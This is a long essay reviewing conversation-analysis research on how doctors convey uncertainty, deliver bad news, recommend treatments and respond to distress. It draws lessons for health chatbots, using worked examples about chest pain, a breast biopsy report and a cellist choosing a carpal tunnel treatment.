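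The answer is longer, but she can use nearly all of it. It is also cautious. A GP who had just examined her might well send her home with only the last two sentences. But the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health advise people with chest pain to seek care directly rather than rely on a chatbot alone.

The reasons also let her correct the chatbot. If she reads that the pain comes from lifting and pressing, she might remember that she also felt it yesterday while running for a bus, and that it went away when she stopped. Pain that comes with effort and goes away with rest suggests a heart problem, so the chatbot should now tell her to get emergency care. Neither of the other replies would have given her a reason to mention the bus.

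When a chatbot names a likely cause, it should say what in the user's account supports that cause and give the specific reason for doubt. It should then name the signs that would change the plan, and say what to do about each and when. In the recordings, patients tended to talk more when doctors gave reasons, and doctors' plans were often vague. The claim that such answers would make a chatbot's users safer is an inference.

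### What candour can cost

Many doctors fear that patients will think them less competent if they admit uncertainty, as *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* describes. When resident doctors in the US saw simulated patients whose cases had no clear diagnosis, 28% didn't mention uncertainty, according to *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*.

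The evidence on trust partly supports them. Besides the American parents, Dahm and colleagues describe a survey of 550 British patients in which plain statements such as "I don't know" were associated with lower confidence in the GP. Patients also minded such statements more than their doctors expected. But when the GP looked something up, patients saw it as harmless or even good. Two American studies were more encouraging. In the larger, which surveyed more than 4,700 patients, doctors who admitted uncertainty got no worse ratings. In the other, with 43 patients, admitting uncertainty was associated with higher satisfaction, but only if the doctor also gave plenty of information and treated the patient as a partner. So a bare "I'm not sure" probably reduces trust somewhat, but the loss seems smaller when the doctor also gives an explanation.

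A chatbot may not need to protect trust as a doctor does. People who trust their GP a little less may stop taking a useful drug, but slightly less trust in a chatbot may lead them to check with their GP, which is often what they should do.

A more serious objection is that listing warning signs could alarm people. A Dutch study of 82 patients found no link between doctors' indirect hedges and patients' anxiety, but a list of warning signs is much more frightening than a hedge. Someone already worried about her heart may read that pain can spread to the jaw, arm or back and start to feel it there. Warnings could also lead to needless emergency visits. OpenAI reported within weeks of the launch that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health. If one in a thousand of them went to an emergency department unnecessarily, that would be 40,000 extra visits a day. The chatbot should therefore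 name only the few signs that would change what the user does, and leave out dangerous causes that the user's answers have made very unlikely.

Expressing doubt can also delay care. A person told that their pain might be indigestion or a heart attack may decide it is indigestion, and one who senses hesitation may keep arguing with a model that already changes its answers too easily. But a chatbot can give firm advice about what to do even when it is unsure of the cause. If the woman's pain turns heavy and she begins to sweat, it should write, "I can't tell whether this is your heart. Call an ambulance now," without mentioning that the pain might come from a muscle.

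## Telling patients bad news

Once a biopsy settles a diagnosis that a GP or a chatbot could only guess at, somebody has to tell the patient. American doctors used to avoid this. Maynard's *How to tell patients bad news* (1997) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of physicians would not tell patients they had cancer, and a similar 1979 survey in which 97% would. Patients still often dislike how they are told. In *Breaking Bad News*, a 2026 survey of women with gynaecological cancer, 47.0% were satisfied with the conversation, and 95.4% thought that the way bad news is delivered should improve.

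### Blunt telling, stalling and forecasting

Maynard, an American sociologist, compares three ways of giving bad news. One is to state it bluntly, with no warning. The patient then has to take it in alone, and may deny it, treat it as a joke or blame the doctor. In *Patients' preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia*, one patient describes knowing about a tumour but thinking little of it until a doctor abruptly said it was cancer.

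A doctor who stalls may start to tell the truth, then retreat into euphemism or false reassurance when the patient asks a direct question or looks upset. The patient may then wrongly think the news is good, or become more frightened than the plain facts would have made them. *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations* (2026), an observational study of cancer doctors, found several cases of this. Doctors used phrases like "tiny gland", obscured the news with jargon, or changed the subject straight after giving it. Some patients asked questions much later that suggested they had only just understood.

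Maynard recommends forecasting, which means signalling that bad news is coming just before giving it. The doctor might say, "I am sorry, but I have some bad news," and wait for a sign that the patient is ready. A grave tone or a closed office door can also serve as a warning. The patient uses the pause to work out what is coming. Often the patient says it first ("It is cancer, isn't it?"), and the doctor only has to confirm it.

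The evidence for forecasting is weaker than the evidence for many findings about consultations. *On "realization" in everyday life* (Maynard, 1996) draws on more than 100 narratives about giving and receiving bad news, and memories of such events are less reliable than recordings. Someone who reacted badly may remember the telling as blunter than it was. Maynard writes only that forecasting "appears to be more effective". He also thinks the right amount of warning depends on what people expect. A family that has coped with a terminal illness for months presumably needs less warning than one waiting for news after a sudden accident.

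### Asking before telling

A doctor can ask what the patient already thinks and use the answer when giving the news. Analysts call this a perspective-display series. *Perspective-display sequences in conversation* (Maynard, 1989) describes its three moves: one person asks for the other's view, the other gives it, and the first then gives their own, taking that answer into account. Before the third move, the asker can add another question to draw out something they can agree with.

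In an invented example, a paediatrician has assessed a four-year-old boy who hardly speaks and concluded that he has an intellectual disability. She asks his father, "How do you think he's doing?" The father says that the boy seems behind his cousins, and not only in talking. "In what other ways?" she asks, and he says that the boy can't follow simple instructions. She can then say, "That's what we found too. He has trouble with learning and understanding as well as speech, and we call that an intellectual disability."

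The father has supplied most of the news himself, so the doctor confirms what he has noticed and names it. If he had said the boy was just a late talker, she would have had to correct him, but she would have known where to start. She could have agreed that the boy talks late, then explained that the tests had also found trouble with understanding.

*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, a 2022 review, describes a series of steps doctors use with terminally ill patients. They ask how the patient is doing and help the patient put the bad news into words before giving their own view. According to the review, this is an effective way to ease patients into accepting a prognosis.

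That effectiveness has a drawback. Maynard points out that askers use the other person's answer to strengthen their own position, and the boy's father would find it hard to dispute a diagnosis he had partly made himself. The series also runs most smoothly when the two views agree, and language models already agree with their users too readily. A chatbot that asks a user what she makes of a scan report should therefore work out what the report says independently of her answer, and use her answer only to decide how to tell her.

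The opening question can also feel like a quiz. The father can answer it because he has watched his son for four years, but a woman waiting for a biopsy result can't know what it shows. If her doctor has the result on the screen and asks what she thinks it is, she may feel that he is making her guess. "What have you been told so far?" is a better question for her because she knows the answer.

### Pairing bad news with a hopeful side

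People often look for something positive after sharing bad news. In *The structure of death announcements*, Holt found that everyday conversations about a death tend to become more positive as they go on, and often end with both speakers taking an openly positive view.

American geneticists often pair bad news with a bright side when they give test results to families of children with disabilities. In video recordings, speakers who did this were working towards an agreement that the news was mixed. For example, a result might confirm a genetic disorder but also show that the parents are unlikely to pass it on to another child. If the doctor and family can agree on both parts, the family doesn't have to sound cheerful and the doctor doesn't have to keep insisting on the bad part.

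The cancer doctors in the 2026 study also offered hope. One did so before giving the bad news, and several did so afterwards by mentioning further treatments. The study can't show which order leaves patients better informed, but offering hope first is riskier because a patient who wants good news may stop listening there. The hopeful statement also has to be true of the particular patient, because offering a comforting generality is close to stalling.

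### How hospice doctors bring up dying

It is harder to start talking about dying than about a test result, because no new finding makes the conversation necessary. Pino, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk*, studied 37 recorded consultations at an English hospice, 14 of which included talk about the patient's decline and death. Doctors most often reached the subject by asking patients to say more about something the patients or their companions had already mentioned, which they did 48 times. They openly proposed the subject only nine times.

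In one consultation, a man with cancer came with his brother, who said the patient panicked when he was in pain. The doctor asked the patient what went through his mind at those times. "It's just cough," he said. The doctor then asked what he thought was going to happen, and the patient said he thought, "Oh this is it now." Without mentioning death, the doctor had given him the chance to bring it up.

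Doctors also returned to things patients had said earlier. A woman with severe heart failure had spoken of fear. When her doctor came back to "the fear of what might happen", she said she had never been frightened of dying until just lately.

Doctors usually suggested such thoughts themselves only after more open questions had failed to draw them out. One asked a patient, "do you worry about what's coming?" When the man with the cough later talked eagerly about joining a clinical trial, his doctor acknowledged that hope and then asked, "do you ever wonder what will happen if they don't have treatment that works?" Neither question used the word "dying".

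Open questions let patients avoid a subject without having to refuse outright to discuss it. One man who had spoken of throwing in the towel explained that he meant stopping his pills, and his doctor accepted that. Another man, who had a tumour in his digestive tract, answered every question about his worries by talking about his back pain. When the doctor asked what he thought was happening with the tumour, he said he tried to shut his mind off it and didn't want to talk about it. She let the subject go and began to close the consultation.

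Patients who are willing to continue the conversation often show it only with a vague phrase, which doctors can misjudge. Pino and colleagues object to the common advice to listen for "cues" because the word implies that the patient is hinting on purpose. A patient who mentions fear may be thinking only of the next attack of breathlessness. Asking her to say more is safer than assuming she wants to discuss death.

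*Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life* (Ekberg, Parry and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 26 sources based on recordings, identified ten practices and drew five recommendations from them. But most research of this kind comes from specialist care in wealthy countries, and customs differ. Most of the Ethiopian patients did not want to hear how long they had to live, and preferred doctors to tell a relative. Maynard describes a similar tradition in Japan. A chatbot with users all over the world shouldn't give survival times to anyone who hasn't asked for them.

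A chatbot could raise the subject the way hospice doctors do, but it has less reason to be as persistent. The doctors asked patients to elaborate as many as six times in a consultation. They had good reason to, because a patient may soon be too ill to make plans, and they could watch the patient's face as they asked. A chatbot could ask a terminally ill user what goes through their mind when the pain is bad. If the user talks only about the pain, the chatbot should stay on that topic.

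### The SPIKES protocol

Medical schools teach a similar approach as a checklist. The best-known one is SPIKES, a six-step protocol that its developers wrote for cancer doctors:

| Step | What the doctor does | Related finding |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private place without interruptions | A closed door can act as a forecast |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands | First move of the perspective-display series |
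| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know | Some hospice patients don't want to go on |
| Knowledge | Warns the patient, then gives the news plainly | Forecasting |
| Emotions | Responds to the patient's distress | |
| Strategy and summary | Checks understanding and discusses what comes next | |

The paper that introduced SPIKES cites Maynard's 1997 article, so the overlap between them isn't independent confirmation. The protocol does add useful detail. Consult QD's *How to deliver a difficult medical diagnosis*, from the Cleveland Clinic, advises doctors to ask whether patients are ready to talk about treatment before bringing it up. It also suggests checking for misunderstandings, since patients tend to overestimate what a treatment can do.

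The individual steps in telling patients bad news are based mostly on professional opinion. *Delivering Bad or Life-Altering News*, guidance for American family doctors, recommends privacy, plain words, some warmth and time for emotions. It gives each of these recommendations a C, the lowest of its three grades, which covers consensus, usual practice and expert opinion.

Better evidence would require agreement on what counts as success. A patient may be very satisfied with a conversation in which her doctor kindly misled her. Koch and Seifart (2024), in *Rethinking parameters of "success" in breaking bad news conversations from patient's perspective*, interviewed 12 cancer patients and argue that satisfaction is too crude a measure.

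A checklist also can't ensure that a doctor uses what the patient says. A student can ask what the patient understands, tick off the step and then give his prepared speech unchanged. In a perspective-display series, the doctor adapts the speech to the patient's answer. *What to say when sharing serious news* (I.M. Matters, 2023), an article for American internists, recommends that the doctor ask what the patient understands, give the news as a headline of a dozen words or fewer, and then answer questions.

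### Chatbots that rehearse bad news and chatbots that give it

*Can AI Deliver Compassion?* (Handler, 2024) describes a role-play in which a chatbot played a clinician counselling a family about a feeding tube for a patient with advancing dementia. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician and computer scientist, set up the exercise and played the worried relative. Afterwards, he hoped doctors would use such systems to practise difficult conversations before having them with patients.

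That was one person trying out a chatbot, but the idea fits the way students already learn. *A study of Chinese medical students' communication pattern in delivering bad news* (Pun, 2021) recorded 50 final-year students in Hong Kong giving bad news to a simulated patient in role-plays. A language model could play that patient as often as a student liked.

A chatbot's success at playing a patient for students is poor evidence that it should give bad news itself, because misreading a real patient's report could seriously harm the patient, while a bad simulation wastes a student's time.

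Patients may still ask a chatbot to tell them bad news. Many can now open scan and pathology reports in an online account, sometimes before a doctor has called. In *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care*, Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 32.6% of 2,002 American adults had used a language model for a health question, though the survey didn't count questions about cancer. They conclude that nobody yet knows how often breast cancer patients consult chatbots or whether doing so changes what happens to them.

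The cited tests mostly measure the quality of answers. In one, 97% of the responses to 908 real medical questions advised the person to consult a professional. In another, physicians tried to expose failures in 888 responses from several models. Depending on the model, they judged 21.6% to 43.2% of the responses problematic and 5% to 13% unsafe. These tests can't measure what a frightened patient does after reading an answer, including whether she calls the clinic.

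### Three answers to a biopsy report

On a Friday evening, a 52-year-old woman pastes a biopsy report into a chatbot and asks what it means. Nobody from the clinic has called her. The report's diagnosis is "invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2", and the cells have oestrogen receptors.

The chatbot could start with the worst possibility: "You have invasive breast cancer. This type can spread to the bones, liver, lungs and brain, and once it has, doctors usually can't cure it." All of this is true, but the biopsy report contains nothing about spread. "Invasive" means only that the cancer has grown out of a milk duct into the surrounding breast tissue. The patient could then spend the whole weekend imagining that her cancer has reached other organs.

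The chatbot could also try to protect her by saying, "The report describes some changes in your breast tissue. Breast changes are very common and most are harmless, so try not to worry until your doctor explains it." She may believe this and not contact the clinic if it never calls. Or she may look up "carcinoma", discover that the chatbot misled her and wonder what else it left out.

A better reply starts with what she knows and wants: "I can explain this report. What has the clinic told you so far? And would you like to go through the result now, or hear it from your doctor first?" She answers that they said it was probably a cyst, and that she can't wait until Monday. The chatbot then writes:

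"I'm sorry, but this is more serious than the cyst they expected. The biopsy found breast cancer. 'Invasive' means the cancer has grown from a milk duct into the breast tissue around it. It doesn't mean the cancer has spread to the rest of your body, and this report can't show whether it has. I'd call the clinic first thing on Monday if they haven't called you by then. Is anyone with you this evening?"

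The first sentence warns her and corrects what she was expecting, and the headline after it is five words long. But a written warning is weaker than a spoken one, because she can skip past it to the word "cancer". The earlier question forecasts the news better. People rarely ask whether someone would like to hear good news now or later, so the question hints at bad news and gives her time to prepare while she types her reply.

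When a chatbot gives a patient bad news, the advice to call the clinic has to come in the same message, because the patient may not write again. Patients often say nothing after a bad diagnosis, and Heritage and Maynard note that this silence may be stoicism. A doctor can stay in the room with a silent patient, but a chatbot can't tell whether the patient is being stoic or has left the conversation.

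Here the chatbot asks whether the person has company only after giving the news, because a third question beforehand would start to feel like stalling. Developers could reasonably have it ask earlier, since clinicians who practised giving bad news by telephone learned to check first that the person wasn't driving and had support nearby.

If she asks what happens next, the chatbot can explain that doctors may need more tests before they recommend a treatment. It can add that cancers with oestrogen receptors often respond to hormone-blocking drugs. The report supports that hopeful remark, but not a promise that she will be fine, because the biopsy hasn't shown how far the cancer has spread.

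If a patient chooses to hear her biopsy result from her doctor, the chatbot should withhold the diagnosis but still tell her to call on Monday. She will probably guess that something is wrong. Offering this choice only when the news is bad would also reveal that it is bad. The chatbot could ask about every biopsy report, but then people with normal results would have to answer a needless and rather alarming question.

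### Whether a chatbot should tell her at all

Sidiropoulou and colleagues give good reasons for a chatbot to send a patient back to her doctors. The chatbot has only what she chooses to paste in, without the scans, the examination or the rest of her history. Nobody has a duty to follow up on what it tells her, and her doctors usually won't know about the conversation.

They also worry that a patient may make up her mind before she sees a doctor. In their example, a woman with a small breast cancer arrives convinced that removing the whole breast is safest, because a chatbot told her that it offers the most "protection". Long-term trials in suitable patients with early cancer found that those who had the whole breast removed did not live longer than those who had only the tumour removed and then radiotherapy. The surgeon sees a firm preference and may not find out that it is based on a mistake.

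But refusing to explain the report wouldn't keep the news from her. *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, a 2022 ethics paper, separates the decision to disclose bad news from the act of disclosing it. In her case, the clinic in effect made the decision when it released the report. A chatbot that answers only "Please discuss this with your doctor" just delays the news, and she can still look up "carcinoma" on a search engine, where she would see the results without first being asked how much she wants to know.

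Chatbots and clinicians should probably split the work. If a patient wants to know what is in her report, the chatbot tells her in plain words. It leaves the choice of treatment and any discussion of her life expectancy to clinicians who have her full record. If a scan report describes a shadow only as "suspicious", it gives no diagnosis, and the chatbot should explain what remains uncertain and which test would settle it.

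When a chatbot hands a patient over to a professional, it also has to do more than end with a reminder to see a doctor. Sidiropoulou and colleagues propose judging a system partly by its "returnability", or whether the patient can get back to a professional with the responsibility and capacity to act. The chatbot could help her find the breast clinic's number, ask whether it has a weekend line, and draft her questions for the surgeon. It could also suggest that she show the surgeon the conversation.

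The case for asking, warning and then telling plainly comes from patients' accounts, descriptions of good practice and expert opinion, nearly all about face-to-face conversations. A developer could test this approach with a chatbot by contacting consenting users a few days later and asking whether they had reached the clinic and what they thought the report had found. Their answers to the second question would show whether the chatbot had reassured them by leaving them misinformed.

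## Recommending a treatment or offering a choice

A surgeon treating early breast cancer may recommend one operation, or describe two and ask the patient which she prefers. If she then asks a chatbot, it also has to decide how much of the choice to leave to her.

### Five ways to recommend a drug

Stivers, Heritage and colleagues (2017), in *Treatment Recommendations as Actions*, examined 697 recommendations for new medicines in primary care visits in southern California and England. They sorted nearly all of them into five forms:

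| Form | Example | Who decides | US | England | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouncement | "I'm going to start you on Bactrim." | The doctor | 65% | 29% | 11% |
| Suggestion | "You could try Claritin for that." | The patient, on the doctor's advice | 21% | 24% | 13% |
| Proposal | "Why don't we put you on the plain Allegra?" | Both together | 4% | 16% | 30% |
| Offer | "Would you like me to give you a stronger pain killer?" | The patient, according to what they want | 5% | 15% | 30% |
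| Assertion | "There is medication." | Left open | 5% | 16% | About as often as a suggestion |

A doctor who makes a pronouncement claims to know what will help (epistemic authority) and to have the right to decide that the patient will take it (deontic authority). When she makes a suggestion, she still vouches for the drug but leaves the decision to the patient. When she makes a proposal, she shares the decision with the patient, usually because she is unsure of the diagnosis or of whether the drug will work. One English GP who suspected constipation proposed that "we try" a mild laxative, and said they might have to look further if the pain didn't go away.

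In an offer, the doctor presents the drug as something the patient might want, not something they need. The doctor who offered the stronger painkiller had just explained that steroid injections had to be a month apart, which could leave the patient in pain between them. In an assertion, the doctor says only that a treatment exists or tends to work. Doctors used assertions when they had reason to expect the patient to be reluctant. The woman who heard "There is medication" had waited two months to come in, and did so mainly because her sister urged her to.

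Patients can easily miss the advice in an assertion. Toerien (2018), in *Deferring the decision point*, found that patients in British neurology clinics overwhelmingly took assertions only as information. A chatbot that writes "Antihistamines can help with hay fever" is making an assertion, and the user may not know whether it is advising her to take them.

The resistance figures don't show that a firm manner makes patients less likely to resist. Doctors in both countries used pronouncements more for acute illnesses and for drugs for infections, which patients often want anyway. They may have saved the gentler forms of recommendation for treatments they expected patients to question.

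Patients may also go along with a recommendation without really agreeing to it. Ford, Thomas and colleagues studied 33 recommendations of antidepressants or talking therapy by British GPs in *Exploring how patients respond to GP recommendations for mental health treatment* (2019). The GPs mostly left the decision to the patient, and patients accepted only 24% of the recommendations straight away. Even so, most patients left with a prescription or the details of a therapy service. Ford and colleagues suspect that patients who go along like this are less likely to start the treatment or keep it up.

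### Lists of options in neurology clinics

British policy has moved towards giving patients a choice. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court awarded damages to a woman whose obstetrician hadn't fully explained the risk of a vaginal birth. The Royal College of Surgeons then advised surgeons to set out the options and let the patient decide.

Chappell, Toerien and colleagues (2018), in *Following the patient's orders?*, looked at how often neurologists offered patients a choice. They used recordings of 223 consultations with 14 neurologists in Glasgow and Sheffield. Of these consultations, 144 included a decision about a treatment, test or referral. The neurologists could recommend something, list the options, or ask for the patient's view ("D'you want to try some steroids?"). The neurologists made about 13 recommendations for every list of options.

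Patients said they had been given a choice in 81% of the visits in which the neurologist listed options or asked for their view, and in 59% of the visits in which the neurologist only made recommendations. Patients agreed to the plan in 99% of decisions when neurologists only recommended, while patient and neurologist agreed on a course of action in 69% of decisions when neurologists listed options or asked for the patient's view. Patients may find it easier to refuse when they don't have to contradict an expert. But neurologists may also offer a choice when they already expect a refusal, or when the decision matters less.

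Whether patients got a choice depended partly on which neurologist they saw. One Sheffield neurologist asked for the patient's view in every recorded visit that included a decision, while a Glasgow neurologist in the same subspecialty did so in 30% of such visits. Neurologists also offered more choice when they were surer of the diagnosis, and less when the decision was about a test. Some recommended that a patient with poorly controlled epilepsy change drugs, then let the patient choose from a list of replacements. This seems sensible, because the evidence for changing was stronger than the evidence for any one replacement.

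A doctor who lists options can still steer the patient. *Generating the perception of choice*, a closer study of the same recordings, describes a neurologist who wanted to record a woman's seizures at home but couldn't get her to agree. He then offered her two options: keep trying to record the seizures, so that he could perhaps treat them, or "just soldier on as you are". Her mother quickly rejected the second. Another neurologist listed two options and recommended one before the patient could answer.

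In both cases the doctor and the patient reported afterwards that the patient had been given a choice. Both said so in 18 of the 19 visits that included a list of options and for which both had answered the question. In the exception, the neurologist told a woman that another epilepsy drug had perhaps a couple of percent chance of working, and that it was her choice. She replied that she would have to stick with what she had. A developer who asks users whether the chatbot gave them a choice will therefore detect a list like hers, where the alternative has almost no chance of working, but not a list slanted toward one option.

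### Preferences before and after a recommendation

Doctors can ask what a patient wants and still recommend something. Barnes and Woods describe Barnes's study of British GPs who asked about preferences and worries before they recommended a treatment. The answers often revealed what the patient thought of the treatment, so the GP could adjust the recommendation before making it.

A doctor who doesn't ask how a patient feels about medicines may learn that she is reluctant to take them only after suggesting one. One of the GPs in Ford's recordings asked a patient whether it might be good to have something to pick her mood up. After two seconds of silence, she said she could try something, but she wasn't one to take a load of tablets. If the GP had asked earlier how she felt about medicines, he could have started with counselling, which he mentioned only after she hesitated.

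Koenig, whose American study Barnes and Woods also cite, treats such reluctance as a chance to learn what the patient prefers or fears. When a user answers a recommendation with "I'm not sure about that", asking what bothers her would help a chatbot decide whether to repeat its reasons or drop the recommendation.

### When patients are left to decide alone

Some patients want advice and don't get it. In *Reconsidering patient-centred care* (2023), the British sociologist Pilnick argues that this is a common result of well-meant policy. Most definitions of patient-centred care call for moving control from doctor to patient. Pilnick drew on recordings from 25 years of research in many kinds of health service and found that attempts to hand over control often went wrong. Clinicians treated medical questions as personal ones, to be settled by how patients "felt" about the options. Patients then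 tried to get advice indirectly, by asking what the clinician would do or what most people do.

Pilnick's explanation is that reformers confused doctors' expertise (epistemic authority) with their right to decide (deontic authority). Patients had good reason to object to doctors who decided for them, but they still consult doctors because doctors know things they don't. She also warns of clinicians who go further and affirm whatever the patient believes, which in a chatbot would be sycophancy.

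Interviews with Dutch cancer patients partly support her. For *Cancer Patients’ Experiences of Burden when Involved in Treatment Decision Making*, Huijgens, Hillen and colleagues (2025) spoke to 24 people with early breast or prostate cancer who had found the decision a burden. Some had lost sleep or were afraid of choosing wrongly. One woman thought doctors should say "This is my advice" and make clear that she didn't have to follow it. Yet most were glad to have had a choice. Because Huijgens and colleagues picked people who felt burdened, the interviews can't show how common the feeling is.

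Defenders of shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient compare the options together, reply that it never meant abandoning the patient. Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians*, include "non-abandonment" in their description of it. They write that patients should know they don't have to decide alone, and that the clinician will make a recommendation if asked, once she understands what matters to them. On this view, the clinicians in Pilnick's recordings were doing shared decision-making badly.

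That answers the objection to the principle, but Pilnick is objecting to what happens in clinics, and Elwyn and colleagues concede that clinicians rarely practise shared decision-making as its advocates describe it. Pilnick also cites reviews that found no clear link between patient-centred care and better health. The two sides largely agree on what a good consultation would look like. The main open question is whether patients should have to ask for a recommendation. If they do, "What do most people do?" should be treated as a request for one.

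Whoever recommends a treatment should also be open about doing so. *Communicative Rationality and Clinical Decision‐Making* calls this an "honest recommendation", in which clinicians state their judgement and their reasons instead of passing off persuasion as neutral information. The reasons matter because, as *Achieving good‐quality consent* points out, a surgeon may favour the operation that he does best or that pays most. A chatbot run by a pharmacy could similarly favour treatments the pharmacy sells.

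*Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* reports that some clinicians often presented their own preference as that of the whole team or of "the guidelines". Chatbots can easily do the same by writing "Guidelines recommend surgery" without mentioning what the guidelines were meant to achieve.

### GPT-4 in four styles

A chatbot could let each patient choose how much guidance to get. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4 in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, using four styles that the physicians Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best for the patient. An informative doctor gives the facts and leaves the choice to the patient. An interpretive doctor also helps the patient work out what she values, and a deliberative doctor may also try to persuade her that some values matter more.

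Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast tumour and had it write a conversation in each style. The paternalistic doctor told her to have the whole breast removed. The interpretive doctor asked what was most important in her life, and she said her children and her job as a legal aide. The deliberative doctor asked about her values and then recommended removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy, because this would disrupt her life less and preserve her appearance.

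So GPT-4 can imitate all four styles on request. But it wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, so the conversations can't show how a real patient would respond. The researchers also told it which style to use, so the conversations can't show what it would do if someone just asked, "Which operation should I have?" A developer could find out by giving a model many such questions without mentioning style, and counting how often it recommends a treatment, lists the options or avoids answering.

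The paternalistic style also made the information less accurate. The doctor wrongly said that removing the breast would "prevent any possibility of recurrence", but breast cancer can come back after the whole breast is removed. A patient who asks for firm guidance should still get an accurate description of the benefits.

Ethicists also worry about the opposite, that a machine will ignore what patients value. Savulescu and colleagues, cited by Zohny and colleagues, called this "machine paternalism" in discussing Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid severe side effects got a ranking based on a priority she didn't share. A language model can avoid this by asking about her priorities, but only if it asks before recommending anything.

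Letting patients pick a style in advance is less reliable. As Zohny and colleagues acknowledge, patients may not know which style suits them, and may need different styles at different times. A woman might want only facts on the day of her diagnosis and firm advice a week later. It would be simpler for the chatbot to respond to what she asks for at the time.

### A cellist with a numb hand

A woman who plays the cello in an amateur orchestra has mild carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a squeezed nerve at the wrist makes the hand tingle and go numb. Her GP has offered her a steroid injection or a night splint and asked her to choose by Friday. She asks a chatbot which she should have.

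The chatbot could avoid the question by saying, "Both treatments can be effective. The best choice depends on your individual circumstances, so please discuss it with your doctor." But the patient's doctor has just told her to decide, so the chatbot would be abandoning her a second time, in the sense Pilnick describes.

The chatbot could also write, "You can have a quick injection, or put up with a splint for months and hope it works." This formally offers a choice, but the wording is as loaded as "soldier on".

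A better answer starts with the facts and then asks about her goals:

"Both are reasonable. The injection usually works faster, so people tend to be better off with it at six weeks, but by six months there's little difference. It can be sore for a few days, and occasionally it leaves a pale patch of skin. The splint has almost no risks, but you'd have to wear it every night. Is there anything you need your hand for soon? And how do you feel about injections?"

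She writes that she has a concert in five weeks and doesn't mind needles. Then she asks, "What would you do?"

An English doctor in Stivers's recordings could tell a patient hesitating over painkillers, "I would take them," because she could imagine herself in the patient's place. A chatbot has no wrists and shouldn't pretend otherwise. But the cellist is asking for a recommendation, and it can give her one:

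"I'd suggest the injection, because it's more likely to help before your concert. If you didn't have the concert, I'd suggest trying the splint first, since it has fewer risks. If you have diabetes, it's best to check with your GP, because the steroid can raise your blood sugar. Whichever you choose, it's important to tell your GP soon if the numbness becomes constant or your thumb gets weak."

The chatbot says what would change its advice, so she can check whether it has understood her. For example, if the concert is only a rehearsal she could skip, she can see that the splint may suit her better.

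Suppose she answers that she isn't sure about the injection after all. The chatbot should ask why. If she has realised that she would dread it for days, that is a good reason to choose the splint. If another cellist has told her that one steroid injection permanently weakens the hand, the chatbot should tell her this is wrong and ask again what she prefers.

### Facts, goals and the recommendation

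When more than one treatment is reasonable, a chatbot should state the facts about each option, including doing nothing where that is sensible, and revise those facts only in response to new evidence. It should ask what the user wants from treatment and accept the answer. If she asks for a recommendation, or hints that she wants one, the chatbot should give one and explain how it follows from the facts and her goals. If she then chooses another reasonable option, it should help her with that.

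The recordings show that patients notice when they get a choice, and that asking early can bring out their preferences. Pilnick's recordings and the Dutch interviews suggest that many people also want advice. None of these studies tested whether patients do better when a doctor or chatbot combines choice with advice.

Under this target, a chatbot also doesn't have to choose between cancer operations. Zohny's patient would need advice on that choice from a surgeon who has seen her scans. The chatbot could still explain both operations, help her work out what she cares about, and suggest that she ask the surgeon, "What would you recommend, and why?"

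### Where the division breaks down

Facts and goals are hard to keep apart because somebody has to choose which facts to mention. The chatbot could accurately tell the cellist only about results at six months, which would make the injection look pointless, or only about results at six weeks, which would make the splint look like a mistake. Asking about her goals first would help, but she may not know she can ask for faster relief until she hears that the treatments differ in how quickly they work.

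A patient's preference can also depend on a false belief. If a woman wants her whole breast removed because she thinks she will live longer, the chatbot should accept her goal of living as long as possible but correct her belief that removing the whole breast will help. If she would simply feel calmer without the breast, the chatbot has no error to correct and should accept her preference. She may give both reasons in the same sentence.

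Some patients don't yet have clear goals. *Choosing how to decide*, a paper on end-of-life care, points out that patients' values can be unclear even to themselves, and that a clinician who knows a patient well may understand those values about as well as she does. Several of the Dutch patients had trouble weighing side effects because they couldn't imagine how these would affect their daily lives. If a chatbot asks such a patient "What matters most to you?", she may make up an answer on the spot, and the chatbot may then base a confident recommendation on it. It would do better to describe an ordinary week on each treatment, ask which would be harder to live with, and suggest that she talk to someone who knows her.

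A chatbot's bias toward one treatment is harder to deal with. Patients nearly always agreed when the neurologists recommended a treatment without offering a choice, but those neurologists differed in their habits. A chatbot used by millions could push nearly all of them in the same direction whenever the options are close. Developers can check for this by changing only the patient's goals in a test case and seeing whether the recommendation changes. For example, if the chatbot still suggests the injection when the cellist has no concert and hates needles, it isn't using her answers.

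## Responding to distress: the Dora telephone calls and tests of chatbot empathy

Doctors expect a patient to be upset by a cancer diagnosis. Worries about a scan, an injection or an ache are easier to miss because patients often mention them only in passing. Barnes and Woods describe several ways patients do this. Danish patients used lulls in the consultation to bring up distress, Finnish patients laughed when they had to say something that reflected badly on them, and American patients introduced embarrassing problems with phrases like "The thing is".

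Patients can also mention a worry while answering a question about something else. Stivers and Heritage (2001), in *Breaking the sequential mold*, focused on one ordinary visit in which the patient kept telling the doctor more than he had asked. Patients have little room to do this during a full medical history because most of the questions call for short answers. Stivers and Heritage found that doctors may not respond to the stories patients volunteer as a friend would, although they can learn a good deal about the patient from them.

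Doctors often respond to a patient's worry by going straight back to the medical agenda. Arreskov, Lindell and Davidsen (2021), in *General practitioner responses to concerns in chronic care consultations*, analysed 14 filmed check-ups of patients with a history of cancer. Most of the GPs moved on from the worry by interrupting the patient, by acknowledging the worry and returning to the check-up, or by sympathising without asking about it. They explored only a few worries, and mostly the physical side of those. *Disclosing and responding to fears* (2004) describes American cancer doctors who responded to patients' fears by turning to "textbook" symptoms.

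A sympathetic phrase can end discussion of a subject as effectively as an interruption. Many of the GPs in Arreskov's study used sympathy this way, and a chatbot does the same when it writes "I'm sorry to hear that" and then lists causes.

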